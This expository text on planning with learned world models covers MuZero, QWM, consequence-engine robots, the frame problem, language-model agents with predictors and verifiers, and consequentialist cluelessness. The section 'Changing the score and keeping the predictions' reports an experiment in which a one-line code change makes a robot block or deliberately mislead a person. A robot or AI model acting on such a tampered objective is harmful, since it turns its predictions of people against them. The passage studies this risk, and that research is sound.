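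The agent can also stop errors from accumulating while it acts. If a robot carries out a ten-step plan without checking its surroundings, there is a 60% chance that everything goes as predicted. In model predictive control, the robot instead takes one action, observes the real state and searches again from there. A wrong prediction then usually causes a detour, though replanning can't help if the robot has already done something irreversible.

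Experiments support short look-ahead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests in which agents learned partly from simulated steps. With models that predict one step at a time, performance on most tasks peaked at one or two simulated steps. MBPO, a method described in *World Models* (2026), starts simulations from states the agent has actually visited and gradually lengthens them from one step to 25. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that learns to estimate the model's typical error in each state, so that the agent looks less far ahead where the model is poor. This did better than using the same depth everywhere.

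A better model allows a longer horizon. The tests in *Reinforcement Learning* included a model that predicts a whole sequence at once instead of feeding each prediction into the next. *SkyJEPA* (2026) predicts changes in a compressed, learned description of a small flying robot's state, and its errors grew more slowly than those of a model that predicted the state directly. An agent can also plan in larger units. If a robot plans a trip as five subgoals instead of 100 movements, its high-level model makes only five predictions in a row.

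Replanning after every action isn't always necessary. In a simple simulated maze, Kapitonova and Ball's network produced 128 actions at a time. Across nine maze tasks, their method scored 24% higher on average than the methods they compared it with, and used a tenth to a hundredth of the computing time. But nothing else moved in those mazes, and a robot in a busy corridor would have to replan more often.

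### MuZero

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaces these uses of the rules with a learned model. It still receives a list of legal moves for the current position, but not for the positions it imagines. To choose an action, it works as follows:

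1. A representation network turns recent observations into a set of numbers, the hidden state s⁰. For Atari video games, the observations are the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them.
2. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
3. A prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and a value, its estimate of the rewards still to come.
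4. A Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's explores these hidden states, counting the predicted rewards along each path as well as the value at its end. If a path has predicted rewards of 0 and 1 and then a value of 5, and γ is 0.9, it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.95.
5. MuZero picks an action, favouring those with the most visits, observes the real result and starts again.

To train the networks, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and runs the model for five steps, using the actions the agent really took. It then adjusts all three networks together to reduce the sum, over these steps, of

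(u − r)² + (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The last two terms train the value and the action probabilities, as in AlphaZero, except that z now includes any rewards earned along the way. In the new first term, u is the real reward and r the predicted one. (The Atari version measures errors in reward and value slightly differently.)

Nothing in this formula compares the hidden state with the real world, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the next screen or board. It can discard anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or the choice of action. Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* if it predicts the same total rewards as the real environment, even if its other predictions are wrong. A delivery robot with such a model could ignore the posters on the walls, which saves a lot of computation. But if its objective covered only deliveries and time, training would not require the model to represent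 vases either. A designer who later added a penalty for breaking them would have to retrain the model before the search could account for the penalty.

In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best program, which used no model. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. In Go, it continued to improve when it searched for up to 10 seconds a move, although it had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, the gains from more search levelled off at about 100 simulations per search, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

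Later studies found that the model was less accurate than these scores suggest. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. Its predictions of total reward were almost perfect for the shortest action sequences but worsened as the sequences got longer. They were also worse for actions that MuZero rarely chose, since it had little data about them. The researchers then removed the policy network's guidance, so the search treated all actions as equally likely to be good. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the value network with random play inside the model. Search failed completely in two of the three tasks. MuZero's policy network therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions whose results the model can predict.

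Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained an extra network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. The pictures became blurrier as the model looked further ahead, especially in Atari games. In Go, the value estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging them during the search cancelled much of the error. More search kept improving play in Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, but thousands of simulations made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

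Deep search may not have been the main source of MuZero's strength. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) found that search helped most during training, when it produced better games and better targets for the networks. Looking only two steps ahead worked surprisingly well, even in Go on a small board.

### Q-Learning with World Models

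MuZero learns partly from the results of searching its own model, so the model's errors can affect what it learns. *Q-Learning with World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents QWM, a method for robot arms that uses a model only to choose actions. QWM trains its policy and its evaluation function entirely on real transitions. The evaluation function, Q(s, a), estimates how well things will go if the robot takes action a in state s.

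At each step, the policy proposes eight actions. The world model predicts the state each would lead to, the policy proposes further actions from there, and the search continues to a fixed depth, dropping less promising lines. The score of each first action is

½ [Q(s₀, a) + r + λV(s₁)]

where r is the predicted reward, V(s₁) is the value the search found for the predicted next state, and λ sets how much that value counts. Dong and colleagues found that a λ of about 0.2 worked best. Suppose r is 0, action A has a Q of 0.60 and leads to a state worth 0.5, and action B has a Q of 0.55 and leads to a state worth 0.9. A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.365, so the robot chooses B. If B's Q had been 0.50, B would have scored 0.34 and the robot would have chosen A. With such a small λ, the search can change the choice only when the actions are nearly equal, which limits the damage a bad prediction can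 do.

In tests, a search depth of 2 generally worked best, and a depth of 1 led to slower learning. The listed settings for the main experiments on simulated arms use a depth of 4 but keep only one line at each level after the first action. Dong and colleagues warn that searching too deep exposes the search to more prediction error. Considering too many actions at each step also sometimes hurt performance, as one would expect if the search was choosing actions whose values were overestimated.

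The researchers tested QWM on four simulated tasks: lifting an object, moving a can, fitting a nut onto a peg, and assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it. It learned faster than EXPO, the method it was built on, with the largest gains on the harder tasks, such as tool hanging. TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2, two leading methods that also use their models in training, succeeded only at lifting within the same number of training steps. Many such methods were designed for frequent rewards, but these two did no better on the other three tasks when the researchers gave them frequent rewards.

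QWM also worked from camera images, using a video model with about 5 billion parameters to predict what the cameras would show next. To save computation, the researchers used the search only while collecting data, not in the final tests. QWM still clearly beat EXPO on some of the five image-based tasks and roughly matched it on the rest. The search slows every decision, which could rule it out for a robot that has to react quickly.

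### Robots with a consequence engine

A designer who can write a simulator doesn't need to learn a model. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they called a consequence engine. In their example, a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole. The engine scores the danger of each action from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, with 4 for a low-speed collision.

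| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person, so here it moves right and risks a collision. A designer might use the same kind of strict priority to put protecting vases ahead of making deliveries. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) reports philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper's view that the robot follows a consequentialist ethics in a limited sense, since it takes account of only one kind of moral consideration.

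In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the person, and the hole was an area marked out in software. Every half second, the engine took both robots' positions from a tracking system and simulated the next 10 seconds for each possible action. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second was enough for 300 simulated seconds, or 30 actions. Looking only 5 seconds ahead would have allowed 60 actions but given less warning. Each action was a move to a point on a grid, and the engine scored it by how close it brought the robot to its goal, but gave more weight to approaching anyone in danger.

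On its own, the robot always avoided the hole. When a second robot headed for the hole, the first robot left its route, made the other swerve away, and then continued to its goal in every run. The simulator assumed that the second robot would travel in a perfectly straight line, which was not quite true. Frequent replanning made up for this, because the prediction became more accurate as the robots got closer.

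The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at once. In Winfield's account of the trials, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), the rescuer saved one of them in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. The rescuer had time to save one, but it sometimes started towards one robot, turned towards the other and reached neither.

Replanning from scratch caused this dithering. Each simulation assumed that the robot would carry out the action being simulated, but half a second later the robot could choose a different one, which made the prediction false. When two options score almost equally, tiny changes in position can repeatedly reverse their ranking. A common remedy is to add a small bonus for continuing with the current plan. If both rescues are worth about 8 points and the estimates vary by 0.2, a bonus of 0.5 keeps the robot on its current plan but still lets it switch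 if the other rescue becomes clearly better.

Winfield and colleagues left out any rule for choosing between the two robots because they thought ethicists should decide whom to save. But a designer can prevent dithering without settling that question by having the robot choose once at random and then stick to its choice.

### Changing the score and keeping the predictions

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested what happens when someone changes the score but leaves the prediction system alone. One humanoid robot stood in for a person, and a second, the assistant, knew which of two buttons on the floor was correct. About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: do nothing, go to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. For each, it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming the "person" would follow its pointing.

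It then gave each robot's final position a score

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance in metres from the wrong button. Ending up at the wrong button scores 0.08, and ending up a metre away scores almost 1. The three versions of the assistant differed in a single line of code, which determined whose score counted.

| Score the assistant maximises | If the person heads for the correct button | If the person heads for the wrong button |
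|---|---|---|
| The person's q (helpful) | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
| Its own q (competitive) | Goes to the correct button and blocks the person | Goes to the correct button |
| Minus the person's q (aggressive) | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that the risk of tampering with such a score raises serious doubts about giving driverless cars and other safety-critical robots ethical decision-making. They considered encrypting the rules or having the robot check them with a secure server, but doubted that either measure would stop a determined attacker.

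The experiment is good evidence that a robot's ability to predict what will help people can also be used to harm them, but it is weaker evidence against giving robots an ethical score. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will go just to avoid them, so leaving out the ethical score wouldn't remove the ability an attacker needs. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that a short list of explicit rules makes the attack much easier. That is a good reason for designers to restrict who can change the objective and to retest the robot's behaviour after every change, however small.

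### The frame problem

Even a correct evaluation function can't account for an effect that the model doesn't predict. The *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, began as a difficulty in logic. A program that reasons from written rules needs rules for what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, that could take 50,000 statements, nearly all of them as obvious as "moving a box doesn't change the colour of the walls". The usual solution is to assume that everything stays the same unless a rule specifies a change. This requires far fewer rules, but if they omit an effect, the program predicts that it won't happen.

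In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs describes a robot in a room full of towers made of soda cans. Its one ethical rule is not to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to the operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down someone else's red tower. But if the operator tells it to face the tower and then go straight ahead, it drives into the tower, because its rules don't connect driving forward with knocking things over. The designer can add that connection, but then has to account for a tower hidden behind another, or one that falls onto the red tower. If the robot can also throw or repaint things, the designer has many more cases to consider.

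Adding every possible effect leads to the opposite failure. Briggs recalls a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the first version of the robot pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come too. The second version works out the consequences of its actions, including that the walls will stay the same colour, until the bomb explodes. The third is still listing irrelevant consequences to ignore when time runs out.

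Simulators and learned models avoid some of this work. A physics simulator can calculate that one tower will fall onto another without a separate rule, but only if both towers are in the simulation. The consequence-engine robot's world model was fixed in advance, so it couldn't have responded to a second hole. A network that predicts camera images can pick up effects nobody listed, but it uses much of its capacity on irrelevant details, which MuZero's designers wanted to avoid. Language models can also suggest effects that a designer has missed.

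If the delivery robot's model doesn't predict that the short route will break the vase, the search never applies the penalty for breaking it, and the robot takes that route however large the penalty is. A general penalty for side effects fails in the same way if it relies on the same model.

A designer can safely leave an effect out of the robot's model if it is the same for every available action, since it can't change which action is best. Effects that the robot can see and reverse are less urgent to model, because it can replan after they happen. The most important effects to model are those that matter to the objective, differ between actions and can't be undone. To find omissions, the designer can have the robot compare each prediction with what its sensors record afterwards, and slow down or stop when the two don't match. This works only for effects the robot can sense, so a robot whose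 camera points forward may never detect a vase it knocked over behind it.

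## Building the agent from a language model

Suppose someone asks a program to move a parcel delivery to Friday on the carrier's website. The program has no list of legal moves, since it can type anything into a search box, and no set of rules for working out which page follows each click. A *language model*, a network trained to continue text, has learned a good deal from its training data about which actions are possible and what they lead to. With different instructions, the same model can propose actions, predict their results, score those results and choose which sequence of actions to explore next.

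The rules of chess give a program a short list of legal moves, the position each move leads to, and an undisputed result at the end of the game. In an agent built from a language model, the model's proposals, predictions and scores take the place of these. All three can be wrong, so the designer has to decide which jobs to leave to the model and which to give to something more reliable, such as an ordinary program or a proof checker.

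### One step of a web task

The customer wants the parcel on Friday and doesn't want to pay extra. The state consists of this request, the text of the current page and everything the agent has done so far. At each step, the agent works as follows:

1. The model proposes five actions.
2. For each action, it writes a short description of the page it expects next.
3. The same model, or another one, estimates the chance of completing the request from that page.
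4. The program carries out the action with the highest score and adds the real page to the state.

| Proposed action | Predicted page | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Click "Change delivery" | A calendar of available days | 0.7 |
| Click "Delivery preferences" | Options for leaving parcels with a neighbour | 0.3 |
| Click "Contact us" | A telephone number and a chat window | 0.3 |
| Click "Track parcel" | A map and the present delivery date | 0.2 |
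| Click "Cancel delivery" | Confirmation that the parcel will go back to the sender | 0 |

The agent clicks "Change delivery". The real page has a calendar, but it also shows a 4-euro charge for Friday that the model didn't predict. The agent discards its predictions and starts again from the real page, where it might find that collecting the parcel from a shop on Friday is free. If its scorer had checked only the day, the agent would have paid the 4 euros.

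If one call to the model produces all five proposals, this step takes 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 calls. A search three steps ahead, with five actions from every predicted page, simulates 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 transitions. The agent needs 31 calls to propose actions, 155 to predict results and 125 to score the last pages, or 311 in all. A task of eight real steps then takes 2,488 calls instead of 88. Keeping only the two best pages at each level cuts the simulated transitions to 25 and the calls to 55 per real step, but one bad score can then remove the right sequence of actions.

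The proposals also limit what the search can find. A chess program lists every legal move, so the best one is always on the list. If the model never proposes "Change delivery", the search can't find it by predicting and scoring the other actions.

### How far ahead the predictions hold

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys language models that predict how an action will change a web page, a program or a conversation. In simple text environments with fixed rules, models trained on recorded transitions predict the next state correctly about 99% of the time. These environments include ALFWorld, where an agent does household jobs such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Accuracy is much lower in a simulated online shop, and for models given only instructions instead of this training.

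Much of the difference depends on whether the current state contains the answer. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor for ALFWorld. It exactly predicted 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. The charge for Friday delivery is hidden like the contents of a closed cabinet. The model can guess that there might be a charge, but the agent has to open the page to find out.

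Errors also build up from step to step, as they do in a robot's world model. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on computer tasks. According to Li and colleagues, the models identified the correct next state more than 75% of the time, but rarely scored above 65% when they had to match a full procedure. Giving the model relevant tutorials improved the agents' results by up to 23% in relative terms, and the predictions stayed useful for about three steps.

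Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, also found that the agent's success rate in ALFWorld peaked at three steps of lookahead, although predicted facts became less accurate with every extra step. Their own agent chooses at each decision whether to look ahead and how far. It succeeded more often than agents with a fixed depth and used less computation. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it completed 88.6% of the tasks, compared with 71.4% before its last stage of reinforcement learning. That stage trained both the choice of actions and the choice of depth, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

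A designer can have the model predict the whole next page or only what changes. A web page can run to thousands of words, and a click may change only a few lines, so predicting the change takes less computation. However, Li and colleagues report that such predictions got worse fastest over several steps. Similarity to the real page is a poor test of a prediction. A predicted page of search results may match the real one almost word for word but leave out the product the agent is looking for, and the agent will make the wrong choice. A rough summary that mentions the product is more useful. MuZero's model leaves out irrelevant detail for the same reason.

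Language models also tend to predict that people will be more agreeable than they are. Li and colleagues describe a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 real participants on 165 tasks, in which many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving. An agent that plans a complaint or a negotiation using such predictions will expect more cooperation than it gets. The usual search methods don't correct this. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* that Monte Carlo tree search for language models normally explores one agent's actions and doesn't model opposing players. If the outcome depends on someone else's choice, the designer has to add an opponent model.

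### Choosing after one simulated step

One-step look-ahead is the way to use such predictions that takes the least computation, and it can work well. Gao and colleagues tested it on 274 household games with a fixed agent that proposed four actions at each step. The agent succeeded in 56.9% of games when it carried out the most common proposal, 66.4% when it used a trained evaluation function to choose among the predicted results, and 70.4% when it used the same function to choose among the true results. The predictions therefore gave about 70% of the gain from perfect knowledge of the next step.

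The evaluation function correctly ranked only 57% of pairs of actions that differed in their chance of success. It ranked 71% correctly in the quarter of these pairs where its two scores were furthest apart. A designer can use this by letting the search overrule the agent's first choice only when the gap between the scores is large.

*Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar loop for agents that answer questions by searching the web. One network, trained on 700,000 recorded tool calls, predicts what a search or a page visit would return. Another learned to score the agent's history by whether it led to a correct answer, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per remaining step, so a correct answer five steps away counts 0.77. Both networks work with any agent that uses the same tools. The table gives results on GAIA, a test of questions that require research and tool use, for agents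 with 4 billion and 397 billion parameters.

| How the agent chose each action | Small agent | Large agent |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 13.6% | 68.9% |
| Carried out four actions, then scored the results by prompting a model | 16.5% | 73.8% |
| Carried out four actions, then scored the results with the trained network | 38.8% | 71.8% |
| Predicted the results of four actions, then scored them with the trained network | 29.1% | 76.7% |
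| Scored four actions without predicting results | 23.3% | 72.8% |

For the small agent, most of the gain came from the trained scorer. Using predictions instead of real results lowered the score by about 10 points, but avoided the searches and page visits for rejected actions. The test had 103 questions, and the large agent's scores differ by at most eight of them, which is too few to rank the methods reliably.

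With 32 proposals per step, the small agent reached 41.7%. The size of its two helper networks, 9 billion parameters each, doesn't explain the gain, because a plain 9-billion-parameter agent scored only 22.3%. But a plain agent with 35 billion parameters scored 57.3%, so a designer with enough memory to run a larger model may do better with that than with a small model and a search.

More proposals don't always help. In 14 of 40 combinations of agent and test, 32 proposals did worse than some smaller number. Zhou and colleagues compared the scorer's choices with those of a strong model that was given the right answer. For the large agent on GAIA, the choices matched 25% of the time with four proposals and 10% with 32. Random picks would match about 25% and 3% of the time. By this measure, the scorer did no better than chance with four proposals, although several of the four may have been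 equally good.

### Trees of predictions and trees of real actions

Early work on search with language models started with deeper trees. In Tree of Thoughts (2023), a model proposed and scored several next steps in a chain of reasoning, and a program kept the best few. RAP (2023) used one model as both agent and predictor in a Monte Carlo tree search. Li and colleagues report that with RAP, a 33-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning on block-stacking puzzles. LATS added feedback from the real environment and written reflections on failed attempts.

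RAP has performed less well on web research. Zhou and colleagues ran it with small current models, and its average accuracy over five tests was 8.0% for the 4-billion-parameter agent and 13.9% for the 9-billion one, slightly below the 8.3% and 14.2% that the same agents scored without any search. With Seer's trained predictor and scorer and four proposals, they scored 18.8% and 25.2%. A small model that proposes a bad action will often also predict a good result for it and score it highly, so a search that uses only that model has little to correct the mistake.

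An agent can avoid prediction errors by carrying out actions in the real environment and then undoing them. This suits software, where a program can restore an earlier version of the files, and games that run in an emulator. On a website, the back button can return the agent to the previous page but can't restore a cancelled delivery. Each attempt also takes time and may cost money. The designer can have the agent try reversible actions for real and simulate the others.

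### Using the predictor as a check

A capable agent's first choice is often good enough, so a designer can use the predictor only to check it. In the parcel task, this takes one call to propose an action, one to predict its result and one to judge it, or 3 calls instead of 11. If the predicted page shows that the parcel is going back to the sender, the program blocks the click and asks for another proposal.

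Li and colleagues describe several versions of this design. In machine learning research, where testing an idea can take hours of training, a system called FOREAGENT predicts which of two solutions will do better and, if it is confident enough, runs only that one. Another system writes imagined test reports for several software patches and runs the real tests on the most promising patch. When every proposal scores too low, a third system, WAC, returns criticism of them to the agent, which then writes new ones. On a set of web tasks, WAC did better than methods that could only rank the original proposals.

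Leaving the agent to decide when to consult the predictor has worked badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) offered agents a world model as an optional tool. Many seldom used it even when it would have helped, and more capable agents were more reluctant to use it. Agents that used it sometimes did worse than without it, because they asked for the wrong simulation, misread the result or failed to act on it consistently. A designer who wants a check before every payment should therefore have the surrounding program run it each time.

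### World models written as code

A language model can also write a program that predicts the results of actions. The search then runs the program instead of calling the model for every transition. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares the two approaches in a small simulated environment.

| How the agent chose its actions | Score | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps ahead with the true rules | 7.5 | Under 0.01 seconds |
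| Three steps ahead with generated code | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| A simple rule with no look-ahead | 5.0 | None |
| Random actions | 3.8 | None |
| Two steps ahead with a language model's predictions | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

The language model's score of zero is partly due to a technical fault. When the program couldn't read one of the model's replies, it treated the action as having changed nothing, and the experiment didn't record how often this happened. The generated code didn't have this problem. Planning with it worked as well as planning with the true rules, and was nearly 3,000 times faster than planning with the language model.

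Code is also easier to test. The designer can run it on recorded transitions, find the ones it gets wrong and have the language model correct the code. Li and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which a language model turned the written rules of games into Python programs. Monte Carlo tree search using these programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, in most of the games.

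The method is much harder when nobody supplies the rules. In *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote simulators of Atari games from recorded play and a short file on each game's objects, actions and layout. In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game full of ladders, ropes and moving enemies, the simulator predicted the player's exact position after the chosen action 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method that combined many small rules. Using the *Mind-Studio* simulator's predictions, the agent reached five of its eight subgoals.

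Code suits the parts of a task that follow fixed rules. A program could calculate the carrier's charges from its published price list, while a language model predicts how the staff will answer a complaint. Li and colleagues note that few researchers have tried combining the two approaches.

### How accurate the verifier must be

A search can only choose a good answer if it can recognise one. Suppose a share p of the model's proposed answers is right, and a verifier judges any answer correctly with probability a. The share of accepted answers that are right is

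pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

| Verifier accuracy | If 20% of proposals are right | If 2% of proposals are right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37% | 5% |
| 90% | 69% | 16% |
| 99% | 96% | 67% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Generating more proposals makes the verifier more likely to accept one, but doesn't change these percentages. On hard problems, where right answers are rare, even a 90% accurate verifier accepts mostly wrong ones.

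Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When Is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured this with database queries and mathematics problems. Tree search needed a verifier with at least 90% accuracy to do significantly better than generating complete answers and picking the highest-scoring one. The language models they used as verifiers were less accurate than that, and with them tree search was 10 to 20 times slower and performed barely better. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so more of them may now pass the threshold, but the table suggests that the threshold rises with the difficulty of the problem.

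*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and coding, search commonly improves results by 10–40% over taking the model's most likely answer. For open-ended writing, the improvement is usually marginal. Search can make results worse when the scorer is only weakly related to correctness, because a longer search finds more wrong answers that the scorer rates too highly. It also wastes computation on easy questions.

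Wei and colleagues suggest using roughly 20–30% of the computation for evaluation. They also recommend choosing how to carry scores back through the tree based on how noisy the scores are. If software tests give a clear pass or fail, the search should keep the best result found below each branch, since one passing program is enough. If the scores are noisy, as they often are for steps in a mathematical argument, averaging is safer because the highest of many noisy scores is probably too high.

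### Explicit search and learned reasoning

A language model can also search without a separate search program, by writing out a long chain of reasoning in which it tries an approach, checks it and goes back if it fails. DeepSeek trained its R1 model to do this by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct final answers. A model that reasons in writing can spend longer on a harder problem, unlike a chess network that runs once per position.

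*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek had hoped to repeat AlphaZero's cycle of search and training. But a language model chooses each word, or part of a word, from a vocabulary of about 100,000, so ten choices allow some 10⁵⁰ continuations. DeepSeek limited the number of branches, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre answers. The search also needed a network to score partial answers, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one good enough for the model to keep improving. DeepSeek still thought tree search could help at run time with a scorer trained beforehand.

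Researchers at Microsoft had published a more encouraging result earlier that month. In *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote Python code for each step of a solution, and the search kept only steps whose code ran. The scorer learned to tell better steps from worse ones without needing precise values. After four rounds of search and training, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 58.8% to 90.0%. AlphaZero's cycle can therefore work for language models when code can check the steps and the problems have known answers, a much narrower setting than general reasoning.

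Theorem proving should be even better suited to search, since a proof checker can verify proofs without error and the agent can undo any step without penalty. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined tree search with a trained value network and, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But Yao (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that some later provers have replaced explicit search with reasoning inside the model.

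Yao compared the two approaches on 423 tasks that required writing a program and proving it correct in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The model, GPT-5.4, had up to 50 calls per task. In the plain version, one agent searched a library of known theorems, submitted attempts and read the error messages. In the tree versions, a coordinating agent sent out other agents and decided which of their results to build on.

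| Method | All 423 tasks | Hardest group of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working without interruption | 95.0% | 87.1% |
| Tree of partial proofs, with a new agent for each attempt | 67.8% | 32.3% |
| Tree of agents' full working histories | 88.2% | 72.6% |

The tree of partial proofs did badly because each new agent received only a partial proof, without the work that had led to it. The new agents had to look up the same theorems again, and made 11.5 library searches for every proof they submitted in the first round, compared with 5.3 for the single agent over its first ten turns. Branching from an agent's full history, including its failed attempts and error messages, recovered most of the loss. A state in this kind of search therefore has to include what the agent has learned as well as the partial proof.

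In the hardest group of tasks, the better tree also had an advantage over the single agent for much of the range up to about 120,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task, because it could switch sooner to a different approach. With more computation, the single agent overtook it because nothing interrupted its work on a promising line. The experiment used only one family of models and a coordinator with no special training, so it isn't evidence against systems like AlphaProof, whose networks learned to guide a search.

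Designers can also use look-ahead in training and leave it out of the finished agent. During reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues had a world model predict the results of several possible actions, and rewarded the policy for choosing those with better predicted results. Success rose from 63.5% with ordinary training to 87.5% in ALFWorld, and from 39.3% to 52.9% in a harder set of simulated science tasks. The finished agent runs without the world model, so it acts as quickly as one trained the ordinary way. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains an agent to imagine consequences as part of its own reasoning. Neither method produces the separate list of predictions and scores that designers can inspect after an explicit search.

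Companies that make leading agents have mostly described learned reasoning, sometimes with several attempts in parallel. OpenAI said in 2024 that reinforcement learning taught its o1 model to correct its mistakes and try another approach. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it got Claude 4's highest coding scores by having the model make several attempts, discarding those that failed existing tests, and using a scoring model to choose among the rest. Google said that year that its Deep Think mode generates many ideas at once and then revises or combines them. None of these accounts mentions a tree search over predicted states. But companies publish only part of how their systems work, and these accounts predate the strongest agents of late 2026, so they don't establish which approach those agents use.

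For a new task, a designer can start with one capable agent that has tools for checking its own work, then test whether a search does better for the same amount of computation. The parcel agent probably needs only a check before it pays or cancels anything, not a search tree.

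## Deciding what to settle by rule instead of by search

A designer who requires the parcel agent to run a check before every payment has settled one choice by rule, and can settle many others the same way. Even an agent with a good objective and a good model can do worse by calculating everything, because the consequences of an action have no end, other people respond to how an agent decides, and agents with the same aim can fail to coordinate.

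### Consequences that never come to an end

A chess program can score a finished game exactly, but most actions outside games have effects long after any search horizon. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (Lenman, 2000) argues that we therefore have almost no idea which of our actions will turn out best, so consequences can't guide us.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The short delay changes who meets whom and when, and therefore which children are conceived, and everything those children do has further effects. Greaves argues that we can't count on these effects to fade or cancel out, because they reach more people over time and random effects rarely cancel exactly. Suppose helping is worth 1 point and causes 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. On average, the total of those effects will be about 80 points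 from zero, and the chance that helping turns out better overall is only 50.4%.

Greaves answers by comparing expected values. For every story in which helping leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The later effects therefore add nothing to the expected difference, so helping is still 1 point better and a search can ignore such effects.

This reply relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and it can produce contradictions. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, the principle gives "red" a probability of 1/2 when the only alternative is "not red", but 1/10 when you list ten colours. Greaves replies that these contradictions rule out only an unrestricted version. Medical statistics depend on something like the principle,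 and the stories about the old lady match so closely that equal probabilities are reasonable.

Greaves thinks the problem is more serious when there are real but conflicting reasons to expect large long-term effects. Giving out mosquito nets saves children's lives, which also affects the size of the population, and people disagree about whether that is good. Suppose the lives saved are worth 10 points and the population effect is worth +50 with probability p and −50 otherwise. The total is

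10 + 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 40

If the evidence allows any p from 0.3 to 0.6, the total could be anywhere from −10 to +20. Further search helps only if it narrows that range. Greaves tentatively considers letting the agent keep the whole range of probabilities. On one version, an action is permissible unless another action is better for every p in the range, so both giving and not giving would be permissible here. The agent would still need another way to choose between them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of case fails, and that even cases like the old lady remain a problem.

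J. M. Burch-Brown offers a more practical reply in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014). We can't trace the distant effects of one action, but we have good statistical reasons to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. This supports following a strategy with a good record instead of forecasting the effects of each action separately.

### Rules that end deliberation

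Dennett (1986), in *The Moral First Aid Manual*, compares moral decisions with chess and points out that life has no checkmate from which to work backwards. His example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Seven years later, he thought nobody could say whether it had been good or bad on balance, even though the years since had been fairly quiet. A chess program, by contrast, can search until the captures stop and then evaluate the position.

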